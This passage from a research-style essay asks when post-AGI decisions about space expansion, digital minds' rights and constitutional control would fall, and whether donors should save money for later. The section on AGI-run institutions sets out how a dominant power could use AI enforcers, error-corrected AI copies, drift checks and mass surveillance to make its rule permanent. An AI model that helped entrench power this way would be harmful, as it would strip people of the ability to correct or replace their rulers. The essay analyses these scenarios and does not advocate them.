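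They then consider ten billion probes, roughly one for every galaxy they think we could reach. In 14 seconds the Sun gives off enough energy to launch them all, but at the present rate of world energy use the launch would take about ten million years. Launching them within one year would take ten million times the power humanity uses today. That is about a thousand times all the sunlight that falls on Earth, so most of the power would have to come from collectors in space.

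Ten-million-fold growth takes about 23 doublings. If energy use grew as fast as industry in the two estimates of an industrial explosion, those doublings would take 12 years at one every six months, or 58 years at one every two and a half years. Expansion at scale therefore has to come after the industrial explosion begins, by a decade or more even on the faster estimate.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, reach a similar timescale with a different method. They imagine an automated mine on Mercury that starts with one square kilometre of solar panels. It digs up the planet, launches the material into space and turns half of it into solar collectors around the Sun, which send power back to the mine. Although they allow five years to process each batch and put it in orbit, the mine uses up the whole planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The collectors' total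 area doubles about every seven months on average, close to the faster of the two industrial estimates. Quicker processing would shorten the project considerably.

The calculation for the 1 kg probe leaves out braking, so the probe would fly past its target at 99 per cent of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg use such probes only for galaxies so distant that the expansion of the universe would slow the probes down most of the way. A probe bound for a nearby star needs some way to stop. For this, Armstrong and Sandberg assume a 30-gram payload that can build copies of itself from local materials. They then calculate how large a rocket would be needed to stop it.

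| Brakes | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Energy per probe | Time at present world power | Time for ten billion at the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 5.5 × 10^17 J | 9 hours | 14 seconds |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 3.2 × 10^18 J | 2 days | 84 seconds |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 9.0 × 10^20 J | 20 months | 6.6 hours |
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.9 × 10^20 J | 11 months | 3.6 hours |

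The masses and energies come from Armstrong and Sandberg, except for one figure for the probe without brakes, which their table prints ten times too high. Their total uses the correct figure. Fusion and fission probes are so heavy because their fuel releases much less energy per kilogram than antimatter, so they need far more of it to stop. The antimatter figure includes the energy needed to make the fuel but assumes that none is wasted, and no existing process comes close to that.

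The calculation leaves out several other energy requirements. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that solar collectors waste two-thirds of their energy and the launcher wastes half of the rest, so each launch needs six times as much energy. At 99 per cent of light speed, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the force of a grenade, so they would send 40 probes to each galaxy to be reasonably sure that one arrived. If industry keeps doubling, it can meet these requirements with a limited delay. A tenfold increase in the energy needed adds 20 months to the wait at the faster rate and about eight years at the slower one.

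The size of the payload could matter far more. Armstrong and Sandberg chose 30 grams partly by comparison with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak tree. An older and more cautious design for a self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes. If the probe without brakes were scaled up in the same proportion, it would need about 17,000 years of the world's present energy use instead of nine hours.

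Dust may also rule out launching probes directly from the solar system to other galaxies, because there is much more of it inside the Milky Way than between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest launching from staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the galaxy. Probes would need many thousands of years to get there, however fast technology advanced on Earth.

A claim on nearby stars would require far fewer probes. At today's world energy use, powering one probe would take two days with antimatter brakes or 20 months with fusion. If energy use grew a hundredfold, a hundred probes could be powered in the same time. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2 per cent of the world's oceans or deserts could supply that much energy. Reaching that level would take between three and 17 years at the two industrial growth rates. A country could therefore send probes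 to the nearest stars long before anyone could settle space on a large scale.

### How a short lead in space could become permanent

Competition over the solar system would probably come first. A country with a brief technological lead can use it to take land, and may keep the land after losing the lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Russia is still powerful, largely because of that territory. The Sun puts out about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so the first country to exploit it could dwarf all the others without attacking them or making them poorer.

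The advantage of starting first depends on how fast industry grows. If two countries have space industries that double every six months, and one starts a year before the other, the leader's industry stays four times as large. If both keep growing until they have claimed everything in the solar system, the leader ends up with 80 per cent of it. With a doubling every two and a half years, the same head start would give it only 57 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the case where the growth rate itself keeps rising, which widens the leader's advantage over time. A latecomer also has to lift its equipment out of Earth's gravity, while industry already in space does not, an advantage Forethought calls having the "upper ground".

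Rivals willing to fight could still end the lead. At first the leader's launch sites, factories and government would all be on Earth, within range of other countries' weapons. Those countries would have to act before the leader's industry in space could support itself. This deadline forces the decision and makes the moment dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse think other countries would be more likely to step in in time if international law clearly banned such a grab.

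A race to the stars would be harder to stop. The nearest star is about 4.2 light-years away, and a probe at 99 per cent of light speed would arrive about two weeks after a beam of light launched with it. A rival who launched more than about two weeks later could not get there first. But a probe with a fission rocket, travelling at half the speed of light, would take more than eight years. A rival could wait four years, launch a probe at 99 per cent of light speed and still win. Launching a slow probe first would therefore gain little while technology was improving quickly. The pressure to launch would be strongest once probes came close to light speed, because later ones could not be much faster.

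People might join this race even if they don't want the stars. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation with no use for other galaxies might still send probes to them, to keep anyone else from taking them and using their resources against it. A government might also send out what they call "police probes" to stop its own dissidents or criminals from escaping. They were writing about alien species over millions of years, and their physics gives humans no reason to hurry, since the nearby stars will still be there in a thousand years. Only the fear that a rival will go first makes expansion urgent, so an agreement among the few powers able to launch could postpone it.

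### Order and dependence

| | Constitutional settlement | Digital rights | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prerequisites | AI powerful enough that its controllers gain great power | AI agents that do business; for welfare and votes, minds that might be conscious | Factories that build more factories; for other stars, a fast launcher and brakes |
| Physical delays | Almost none for the chain of command; years of talks for a formal constitution | Few, since copying a mind needs only hardware | 3 to 17 years for a hundredfold rise in energy use, 12 to 58 for a mass launch, then at least four to the nearest star |
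| What forces a decision | Developers have to choose whom the AI obeys | Unpaid debts and other disputes; rapid growth in the number of digital workers | A rival who could take the resources first |
| Could agreement defer it? | The formal constitution, yes; the chain of command, only by not building the AI | Votes, yes; responsibility for debts, hardly | Yes, while few can launch and others can see them do it |

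Decisions about the chain of command would probably come first, followed by contracts and liability, then the resources of the solar system, and finally the stars. The question of whether digital minds should vote could come up at almost any point after the first step. Only the first two steps clearly fall within months or a few years of AGI. The contest for the solar system would also fall in that period if industry doubled every few months, but large-scale settlement of other stars would come well after it.

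The later decisions are separate from the first only if the first leaves them open. If a single board commands superintelligence and nobody can overrule it, the board can also decide what digital minds may own and who may leave the solar system, even if those questions come up years later. Philanthropists who wanted to influence the division of space would have to influence the board before it took control. If several governments and companies share power, the later decisions remain open and can go in different directions.

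The order matters in a divided world too. If digital minds can own property before countries divide up the solar system, some of them could bid for asteroids on their own behalf; otherwise, their owners will make the claims and keep the proceeds. A constitution meant to apply to all our descendants is also easiest to agree on before anyone moves away from Earth, while everyone can still take part in the same negotiation. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast pointed out that all humans still live on or just above one planet, and that they will eventually be too spread out to coordinate.

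### If superintelligence comes years after AGI

Anton Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, expects the gap between AGI and superintelligence to last years at least. His reasons are slow adoption, the time it takes to build more computing capacity, and the new technical breakthroughs that researchers may need. He offers this as a judgement, without numerical estimates, and says most of his argument doesn't apply if there is a rapid intelligence explosion.

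A gap like this between AGI and superintelligence would give people more time to decide who controls superintelligence, since no company would gain overwhelming power the moment it reached AGI. It would do little to delay decisions about digital rights, because AI agents would already be signing contracts and companies could already be running millions of digital workers. Expansion into the solar system might also begin before superintelligence, because robots and factories designed by AGI could be enough to start an industrial explosion. Countries might then be arguing over digital workers and asteroids before they had settled who controls the most powerful AI.

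Leicht doesn't think the extra time would be calm. He expects AGI to displace many office workers, who could push governments into hasty crackdowns or welfare schemes they can't afford. Countries without access to the best AI might fall behind and attack before their rivals became too strong. Legislators who already struggle to understand social media would have to regulate something that changed much faster. Yet he thinks governments will take drastic proposals about superintelligence seriously only once AGI is in wide use. The decisions would be spread over more years, but some of the most important would still fall when governments were least able to cope, and even a gap of ten or twenty years is very short for someone who had planned to save for centuries.

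### The law in late 2026

Some American states have already tried to settle whether AI can be a legal person. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further, declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from owning property. These measures came before any court faced a plausible claim by a digital mind, and a later legislature can repeal them. They also allow the business uses MacAskill has in mind, because a company is already a legal person and can sign contracts and own property even if AI agents do nearly all of its work.

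International space law is older and vaguer. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from appropriating the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by occupying them or by any other means. It doesn't clearly say whether a private company may mine an asteroid and sell the metal. The United States holds that it may, both in the 2015 law and in the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for space exploration that it launched with seven other countries in 2020. Under the Accords, extracting resources does not in itself amount to national appropriation. MacAskill would like states to agree on a reading of the treaty that makes it clearly illegal to take resources on the principle of "seizers keepers". Delegations at the 2025 session of the UN's committee on outer space still disagreed about how existing law applies to mining on the Moon, according to the National Space Society's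 *NSS COPUOS 2025 REPORT* (2025).

In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that countries were likely to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The document they cite, UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV Non Paper by the Office for Outer Space Affairs*, only partly supports this. The UN office proposed a conference in Vienna to mark the Outer Space Treaty's 60th anniversary and described it as a good occasion for more states to join existing treaties. The plan in UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document* is similarly modest, with two days of high-level speeches, a short political declaration and signing ceremonies for existing treaties.

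Even the conference is uncertain. In July 2026 the Secure World Foundation, a space policy non-profit, reported that many states wanted to hold it in 2027 but that the committee had not reached consensus. Austria had offered a large contribution, but the budget still had a gap, and Italy was to lead further informal talks over the following months.

A separate negotiation is more relevant to the ownership of space. According to a post by the UN office on the site Gondola, states have begun negotiating draft principles on the legal aspects of space resources and aim to finish in 2027. Another group is due to make recommendations by the same year on coordinating activity on the Moon. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected such talks, but a new treaty is not in sight. Principles would not bind states as a treaty does, and the negotiators are thinking mainly of mining on the Moon and asteroids over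 the next few decades, not of self-building industry or probes to other stars.

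## Would those decisions be final?

Utah's legislators could repeal their law on AI personhood next year, and the founders of a world government might leave their successors the same freedom. Compression would then bring the constitution forward but still leave a later turning point. If delegates signed a constitution three years after AGI and their successors could rewrite it in year 300, someone who had saved for the rewriting could still spend the money on it. The argument that saving has lost its point therefore holds only if the timetable is fast and nobody later reopens the decisions.

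Finality is a matter of degree. Amending a constitution is usually harder than influencing the first draft, so a reopened decision may offer less influence than the original. But if a question stays open for three centuries and somebody then settles it permanently, that is a late turning point, and perhaps a more important one than the original decision.

### What lock-in means

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if there is "notable uncertainty" about how it will turn out in the long run before that time, and "a much smaller set of possibilities that have non-trivial probabilities" afterwards. Human extinction meets this definition. So would independent groups scattering across space, if that made global coordination permanently impossible. They worry most about global value lock-in, in which every powerful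 actor holds values from a much narrower range than before and is very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) uses a stricter definition, on which key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues object that whether something is almost impossible to change depends on who would change it. A ruler who could free his subjects tomorrow, but never will, has not made anything impossible. The LessWrong post *What is lock-in* lists another definition, from Stafforini and Vandermerwe, which counts a property as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. This definition includes things that could never have been different, such as the existence of gravity.

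MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he looks for effects that could easily have been different, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change the expected value of the future. Such effects can persist even if the world keeps changing. If either the United States or China came to dominate after superintelligence, its government might change beyond recognition over the centuries, but which country had come to dominate could still matter enormously.

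Predictability is the hardest requirement to meet. If rulers stopped dying, for example, they might cling to their errors or slowly learn from them. A change that lasts a very long time can leave us unsure whether the future has become better or worse.

### An institution run by AGI

Every regime so far has depended on people who could desert it, misread its rules or die. Finnveden and colleagues describe how a power with no serious rivals could use AGI to escape this dependence:

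1. It trains an AI to understand its constitution, including how the authors would settle cases they never foresaw. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of the Supreme Court.
2. It keeps copies of that AI in distant places and repairs any that differ from the majority. If each of three copies independently has a 1 per cent chance of damage between checks, the chance that most of them go wrong is about 3 in 10,000. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000.
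3. It gives the work of soldiers, police and officials to AI systems that are loyal to the constitution, and bans the building of any that aren't.
4. It checks these systems for drift, since they have to learn on the job and learning might change their goals. For an important decision, it starts up several fresh copies of the original AI, gives them the evidence in different orders and compares their answers. It also resets working systems often and has less experienced copies supervise the others.
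5. It stops anyone else from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or leaving for parts of space it doesn't control.

The last step might involve watching everyone. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an extreme version with one loyal AI for each person. In 2022, renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost $700 trillion a year, several times world output. But the price of computing has fallen between six- and 300-fold per decade, and ten years at the faster rate would cut the cost to about $2 trillion a year.

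The chips of 2022 could run only a few million such systems. If that number grew 25-fold a year, as current trends would allow, it would pass eight billion after about two and a half years. Surveillance on this scale could therefore arrive within the compressed period, though Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant power would need that much.

They are confident about storage and defence but less sure that anyone can keep an AI's goals fixed. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years, and they are especially confident about millions of years on Earth. These claims are about feasibility and have little bearing on how likely anyone is to do it. They also don't claim that such institutions would be possible as soon as AGI arrives.

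The design needs only human-level AI, and a dominant power could use slow, wasteful methods to make that AI safe because it could ban faster competitors. A government in a close race would risk falling behind if it used those methods. Two rivals might still bind themselves by treaty if each could inspect the other's military AI well enough to confirm that it would enforce the agreement.

### Other mechanisms and when they would arrive

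MacAskill adds several ways today's values could outlive the people who hold them. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he expects many of these changes to come "in quick succession" if AI brings explosive progress. He doesn't date them separately, so the timings below are rough inferences from the likely pace of software, biology and industry.

| Mechanism | Source of change it removes | Within a few years of AGI? |
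|---|---|---|
| AGI-enforced institutions | Disloyal officials, shifting interpretations | A first version, probably; one that reliably resists drift, later |
| Indefinite lifespans | Death and succession | Yes for AI systems; probably later for people |
| Designed successors | New generations with new values | Yes for AI systems; decades for children, who still have to grow up |
| Self-modification | Changes of mind | Perhaps for digital minds; later for human brains |
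| Technological maturity | Upheaval from new inventions | No |
| Defence-dominance | Conquest | Possibly on Earth; between stars, only after settlement |

Longer lives for dictators may matter less than they seem to. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with the copies. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, because most lose power for other reasons. The effect may be larger in one-party states, since the economist Bryan Caplan, whom they also cite, thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

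Designed successors could be available sooner and do more to make decisions last. Most new minds after AGI will probably be artificial, and their makers will choose what they want. A dictator wouldn't need to spy on citizens who were built to admire him. Democracies could also make less moral progress, if it depends on young people growing up to disagree with their parents. Self-modification would let adults choose their own desires too. A zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, or make himself want both to obey his teacher and to keep that desire forever.

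Technological maturity, the point at which people have discovered every major technology, is the furthest away. Even several centuries of progress in a decade might not come close to reaching it, although inventions may become less disruptive as fewer remain.

Defence-dominance means that holding territory is much easier than taking it. In a footnote to Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill counts nuclear weapons as defence-dominant, because even a much stronger country won't attack if it expects nuclear retaliation. He thinks star systems are also more likely than not to be defensible. An attacker would have to cross light-years in plain view, and would know its targets' positions only from years earlier. Whoever received the stars first might therefore keep them. But *Better Futures* adds in another footnote that fixed borders don't amount to lock-in, because ideas can still spread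 across them.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime can start before it has all this technology. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably hold power for ten years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and the 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. At each stage, the leaders' method only has to last until they have a better one.

If every stage succeeds, the point of no return was the start of the first ten years, when the leaders had little more than police, cameras and loyal officials. MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity. He suggests that the American founders may turn out to have reached it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on its liberal ideals. In that case, the decisive moment came in the eighteenth century, though nobody could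 have known it then.

If the leaders have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage, they have a 35 per cent chance of completing ten stages, or 10,230 years, and about a 6 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. To have a real chance of lasting forever, they have to reduce the risk from one stage to the next. If it halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, their chance of permanent rule is 81 per cent. Because each stage is twice as long as the last, the annual risk then has to fall to about a quarter of its previous level each time.

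In the conservative scenario for research, the first ten years could contain about 280 years' worth of ordinary progress. That would give such a regime many new tools of control, but also expose it to inventions that might bring it down. MacAskill expects this danger to give its leaders a reason to start early, because surveillance that protects the public from homemade bioweapons also protects the government. Finnveden and colleagues add that a group could begin before it agreed on what to make permanent, and become less likely to change its mind as it went on.

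### How much would this century settle?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in value. If V is the value of the future and F is everything that happens by 2100, then

Var(V) = E[Var(V | F)] + Var(E[V | F])

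The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that remains in 2100, and the second is the uncertainty that the century's events resolve. On MacAskill's figure, the second term is a third of the total, so two-thirds of the variance would remain in 2100. Many decisions worth influencing would presumably remain too, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything important will be over within a few years after AGI.

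The figure is a personal judgement and an average, so it is consistent with very different possibilities. This century might be certain to settle a third of what matters, or there might be a one-in-three chance that everything is settled by 2100 and a two-in-three chance that nothing is.

It also includes futures in which AI never speeds history up. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of explosive progress this century, and that a slower century would settle nothing. For the average to be a third, the explosive futures would have to settle about 56 per cent of the variance, leaving 44 per cent for later. Someone who assumes compression should therefore expect less than two-thirds to remain. Some of what remains will depend on luck, or on facts about the universe that no decision can change.

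### Old upheavals and new rivals

History gives good reason to doubt that anything will be final. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich, for example, lasted 12 years. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves wildly until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that long disorder can end, but the ball settles because of friction. The case for lock-in depends on finding something that would slow history in the same way.

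One of MacAskill's own examples shows how much has to go right for a decision to be final. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 to eradicate Catharism, a Christian sect in southern France. About 200,000 Cathars died, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Less than two centuries later, the Church lost much of the continent to Protestantism, which spread partly because of the printing press. The crusade supports MacAskill's view that powerful people will try to entrench their beliefs, but the Church's later losses show that eliminating one rival doesn't protect a regime from the effects of a new technology.

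In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response to an earlier book by MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson made a broader case against lock-in. He points out that immortality doesn't guarantee power or stable values. Bacteria were long thought immortal, yet they compete fiercely. Firms and cities can outlive any person, and their values often change. Permanent control would require one organisation to take over the world, and Hanson doubts that any AI will get far enough ahead of the rest to do that. Even if one did, he expects it would meet alien rivals in about a billion years.

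Karnofsky argues in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) that technology could remove most sources of instability but might well leave competition between societies in place. That competition could end if the first developer of advanced AI gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, if the great powers divided up the galaxy and kept to the deal, or if settlements in space proved easy to defend.

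But the future may not stay open even if rivalry continues. Karnofsky thinks the most aggressive and hard-working digital beings might spread until they filled most of the galaxy. This outcome would be hard to change even though nobody had chosen it, so for someone saving to influence a late decision, it would be as bad as a dictatorship.

Finnveden and colleagues give a reason to expect weaker selection. If people can give an AI any goal without making it less capable, kind societies could compete just as well as ruthless ones. Their shares of power would then depend more on where each started, which would again make early decisions last.

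### Drift and faster time

Hanson also observes that software "consistently rots" even though it is immortal. Error correction only partly solves this, because it preserves the program but not the conditions in which the program made sense. For example, an AI could store the rule of one vote per citizen perfectly and still have to decide whether a digital citizen's copies count as citizens.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest asking many fresh copies of the original AI and seeing whether they agree. If they don't, a cautious institution could avoid the question, or even halt philosophy and technology so that such questions stop arising. Halting technology might work for a power with no rivals, but any other power would fall behind, so competition would make drift harder to fix.

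Goals could also change in a less worrying way. Societies that think hard about ethics might all reach similar conclusions, whatever values they started with. Early choices of values would then make little difference in the end, except in societies that had forbidden such thinking.

Faster thinking makes stability harder still. Suppose a hundred subjective years passed in each calendar year, and a regime faced a 1 per cent risk of collapse per subjective year. To last ten calendar years, it would have to survive a thousand subjective ones. Its chance of doing so would be less than 1 in 20,000, compared with 90 per cent at the old pace. Not every threat grows as thinking speeds up, since faster intellectual progress wouldn't by itself make a loyal army disloyal. But the first ten years of MacAskill's sequence could be far more turbulent than any ten years so far.

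Finnveden and colleagues think this turbulence would push people to seek stability. Leaders who wanted only to live out their natural lifespans safely might have to make society much more stable than it is now, and making it even more stable might then take little extra effort.

They could also choose to make only the procedure permanent. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that resists all changes except those made through processes it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. Under such an institution, a vote three centuries after AGI could still change almost everything. MacAskill has reasons to favour something similar, since he warned in a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that fixing today's best guesses forever could make errors permanent before anyone noticed them. Hanson worries that a central power strong enough to keep later changes possible would also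 be strong enough to prevent them.

Karnofsky concludes that the odds favour lock-in over long periods, because an open society can close at any time but a locked-in one can't reopen. If the chance of closure were 1 per cent per century, an open society would have even odds of lasting about 6,900 years. If the risk instead followed subjective time and thinking sped up a hundredfold, it would have even odds of lasting about 69 calendar years.

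## Is there still a reason to save resources for later?

If some decisions stay open after AGI, a donor could save money to influence them. Compression weakens the financial argument for saving, because a few years leave little time for money to grow. It weakens the argument for waiting to learn more much less, because a few years of AI research could teach a donor a great deal.

### The case for patience

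For someone who cares about the next billion years, a delay of two centuries matters very little in itself. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. At that rate, as 80,000 Hours noted when introducing an interview with Trammell, a donor who put $1,000 into shares instead of giving it away would leave $17 million. The world would be richer by then too, so MacAskill also considers the donor's share of its wealth. If returns exceed world growth by one percentage point, that share grows about sevenfold over the 200 years.

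In Trammell's model of giving, diminishing returns are a reason to spread spending over many years. The donor also discounts later spending at a rate δ. For someone who cares equally about all generations, δ consists mainly of the annual chance that extinction or lock-in will end the opportunity. If influentialness stays constant, the best fraction of the fund to spend each year is

r − (r − δ)/η

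where r is the rate of return and η measures how quickly returns diminish. When η = 1, every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, and the formula reduces to δ. A donor who puts the annual chance of extinction or lock-in at 0.5 per cent should then spend 0.5 per cent of the fund each year and invest the rest. If compression raised that chance to 20 per cent, the same donor should spend 20 per cent. The rate of return drops out because a higher return makes saving more rewarding but also makes the donor richer later, when extra money does less.

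Trammell (2020) concludes in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. The case is stronger when there are less patient donors, since they will fund today's projects anyway. Trammell (2021) finds in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* that patient funders often spend nothing for long periods. Donors can already follow this advice, and *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* mentions the Founders Pledge Patient Philanthropy Fund as one option.

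An obvious objection to saving is that the recipients could invest the money themselves. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* describes a donor who gives $10 billion to poor people now. If the recipients put it in an index fund that returns 7 per cent a year, they and their heirs will have $8.68 trillion in 2126. This is a good objection to saving for poverty relief, but it has less force against saving for a late hinge, because nobody can give money today to the delegates at a convention that doesn't exist yet.

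MacAskill's case for saving relies even more on growing knowledge than on interest. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that women and people of other religions had lesser moral standing. We should want such a person to have passed money on to us instead of spending it on what seemed good at the time. Our own understanding has gaps too. For example, MacAskill thinks we have no good theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value.

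To illustrate what knowledge is worth, he imagines a choice that does one unit of good if the donor gets it right and nothing otherwise. If we have a 60 per cent chance of choosing correctly and our successors have an 80 per cent chance, we should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units to let them choose. He doesn't think this justifies waiting forever, because learning eventually slows down and each generation that waits has less of the future left to influence.

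### Waiting three years instead of 200

Now suppose the late hinge comes three years after the early one. At 5 per cent a year, money grows only 1.16-fold between them, and the donor's share of world wealth grows 1.03-fold. Saving a unit of money does more good than spending it only if

(1 + r)^T × m × (1 − q) > 1

where T is the number of years, m is later influentialness relative to now, and q is the chance that the donor loses the money or that it buys no influence. The table gives the value that m has to exceed if returns are 5 per cent and the world economy grows by 4 per cent.

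| Wait | Chance of loss or no influence (q) | m needed, counting money | m needed, counting share of world wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 90% | 0.0006 | 1.5 |
| 3 years | 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 |

It makes sense to count donors' money if the price of influence stays the same, as it might for legal research, but to count their share of total wealth if they have to outbid other people, as they would in MacAskill's imagined auction of solar systems.

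A donor who measures resources in money and saves for 200 years can accept a 90 per cent chance of failure and opportunities 1,700 times worse than today's. If the donor saves for only three years, even a modest risk of failure means that later opportunities have to be better than today's for saving to be worthwhile.

The 17,000-fold figure already overstated the long-run case for saving. If a fund grows one percentage point a year faster than the world economy, its share of the economy rises about sevenfold over 200 years. But if it also faces a 1 per cent annual chance of confiscation or collapse, it has only a 13 per cent chance of surviving that long, so its expected share barely changes.

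A donor who starts saving ten years before AGI has 13 years until the late hinge, and the money grows 1.9-fold in that time. If the donor counts money and the risk of failure is 20 per cent, m then has to exceed only 0.66. Most of that growth comes before AGI arrives, so compression does not remove it.

The test also assumes that the last million does as much good as the first. With diminishing returns, a donor who narrowly fails the test should still save some of the fund. If η = 1 and the donor can spend only at two moments, the best ratio of early to late spending is 1 to m(1 − q). If the late opportunities are as good as the early ones (m = 1) but have a one-in-five chance of never arriving (q = 0.2), the donor should spend 56 per cent of the fund early and save 44 per cent, whatever the interest rate.

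### Returns during an explosion

An assumed return of 5 per cent a year may be far too low once machines can build more machines. At 100 per cent a year, money would grow eightfold in three years. Even with a 50 per cent chance of failure, a donor who measures resources in money could break even on later opportunities only a quarter as good as current ones.

Standard economics gives some reason to expect high rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be much richer will save less and borrow more, which pushes up real interest rates. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either, so rates rise whether AI turns out well or badly. The textbook relation is

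r = ρ + γg

where g is expected growth in consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and ρ covers impatience and the risk of death. With ρ at 1 per cent and γ at 1, growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent, which Chow and colleagues use as their threshold for transformative AI, gives 31 per cent. They find that higher expected growth does go with higher long-term real rates, using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts for 89 countries, but no country in their data expected growth anywhere near 30 per cent.

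In the forum post that became this paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates. Many economists don't share those expectations. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives a median forecast of 2.5 per cent annual growth through 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some of these economists pointed out that power plants and robotic factories take many years to build.

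To benefit from a jump in interest rates, a donor would have to lend for short periods or own assets whose income rises with the boom. A long-term bond bought today locks in today's rate. If real rates rose from 2 to 12 per cent, a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end would lose 94 per cent of its market price.

Economists also disagree about whether safe rates would rise. Caleb Maresca of New York University has published models with opposite results. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the amount of AI labour households get depends on how much wealth they own when AI arrives. They therefore save heavily beforehand, but because everyone does so, nobody ends up with a larger share. Lenders demand extra interest because the capital they lend would otherwise have secured them more AI labour. Blockworks reports that one-year rates in the model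 rise to between 10 and 16 per cent.

In the 2026 model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent, but the safe rate falls to near zero while the extra return on shares rises from 6 to over 20 per cent. At those rates, a donor who owned shares would increase their part of world wealth by about a quarter in three years on average, while one who kept money in safe bonds would lose about a quarter. Jessica and Jonathan Wachter (2026) find smaller changes. They infer expected long-term growth of about 7 per cent from AI investment and industry forecasts, with safe rates up by half a percentage point and the extra return on shares up by about three points.

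Yields on long-term American government bonds fell around major AI model releases, which doesn't support the simple view that faster AI progress raises safe interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

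In a simple model, falling yields mean investors expect slower growth or see less chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations compatible with faster growth. AI profits might go to rich people who save a lot and want safe assets, or AI might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which explanation is right. High growth may therefore not bring donors a high return on safe savings.

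Other investors may already have bid up the price of AI shares, which is a problem for anyone buying them to fund a late hinge. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI. They pay a premium, partly because they can't buy the private AI capital that would protect them better. The paper deserves extra caution because an AI system wrote everything except Chen's preface.

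Trammell and Patel make the best case for saving in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025). Today, machines need people to run them, so each machine earns less as owners accumulate more of them. Once robots can do all the work, an extra robot will remain useful however many there already are. They expect interest rates many times higher than 5 per cent, and they think almost everything will eventually belong to whoever starts out rich, saves the most and takes the right amount of risk. Foundations that spend slowly would gain an ever larger share of income. The American rule that foundations must spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year would hardly slow them down.

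Albrecht explains in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that this argument depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Most past estimates suggest that they can't replace them easily enough for it to hold. Trammell and Patel accept that evidence about the past but expect that to change with full automation.

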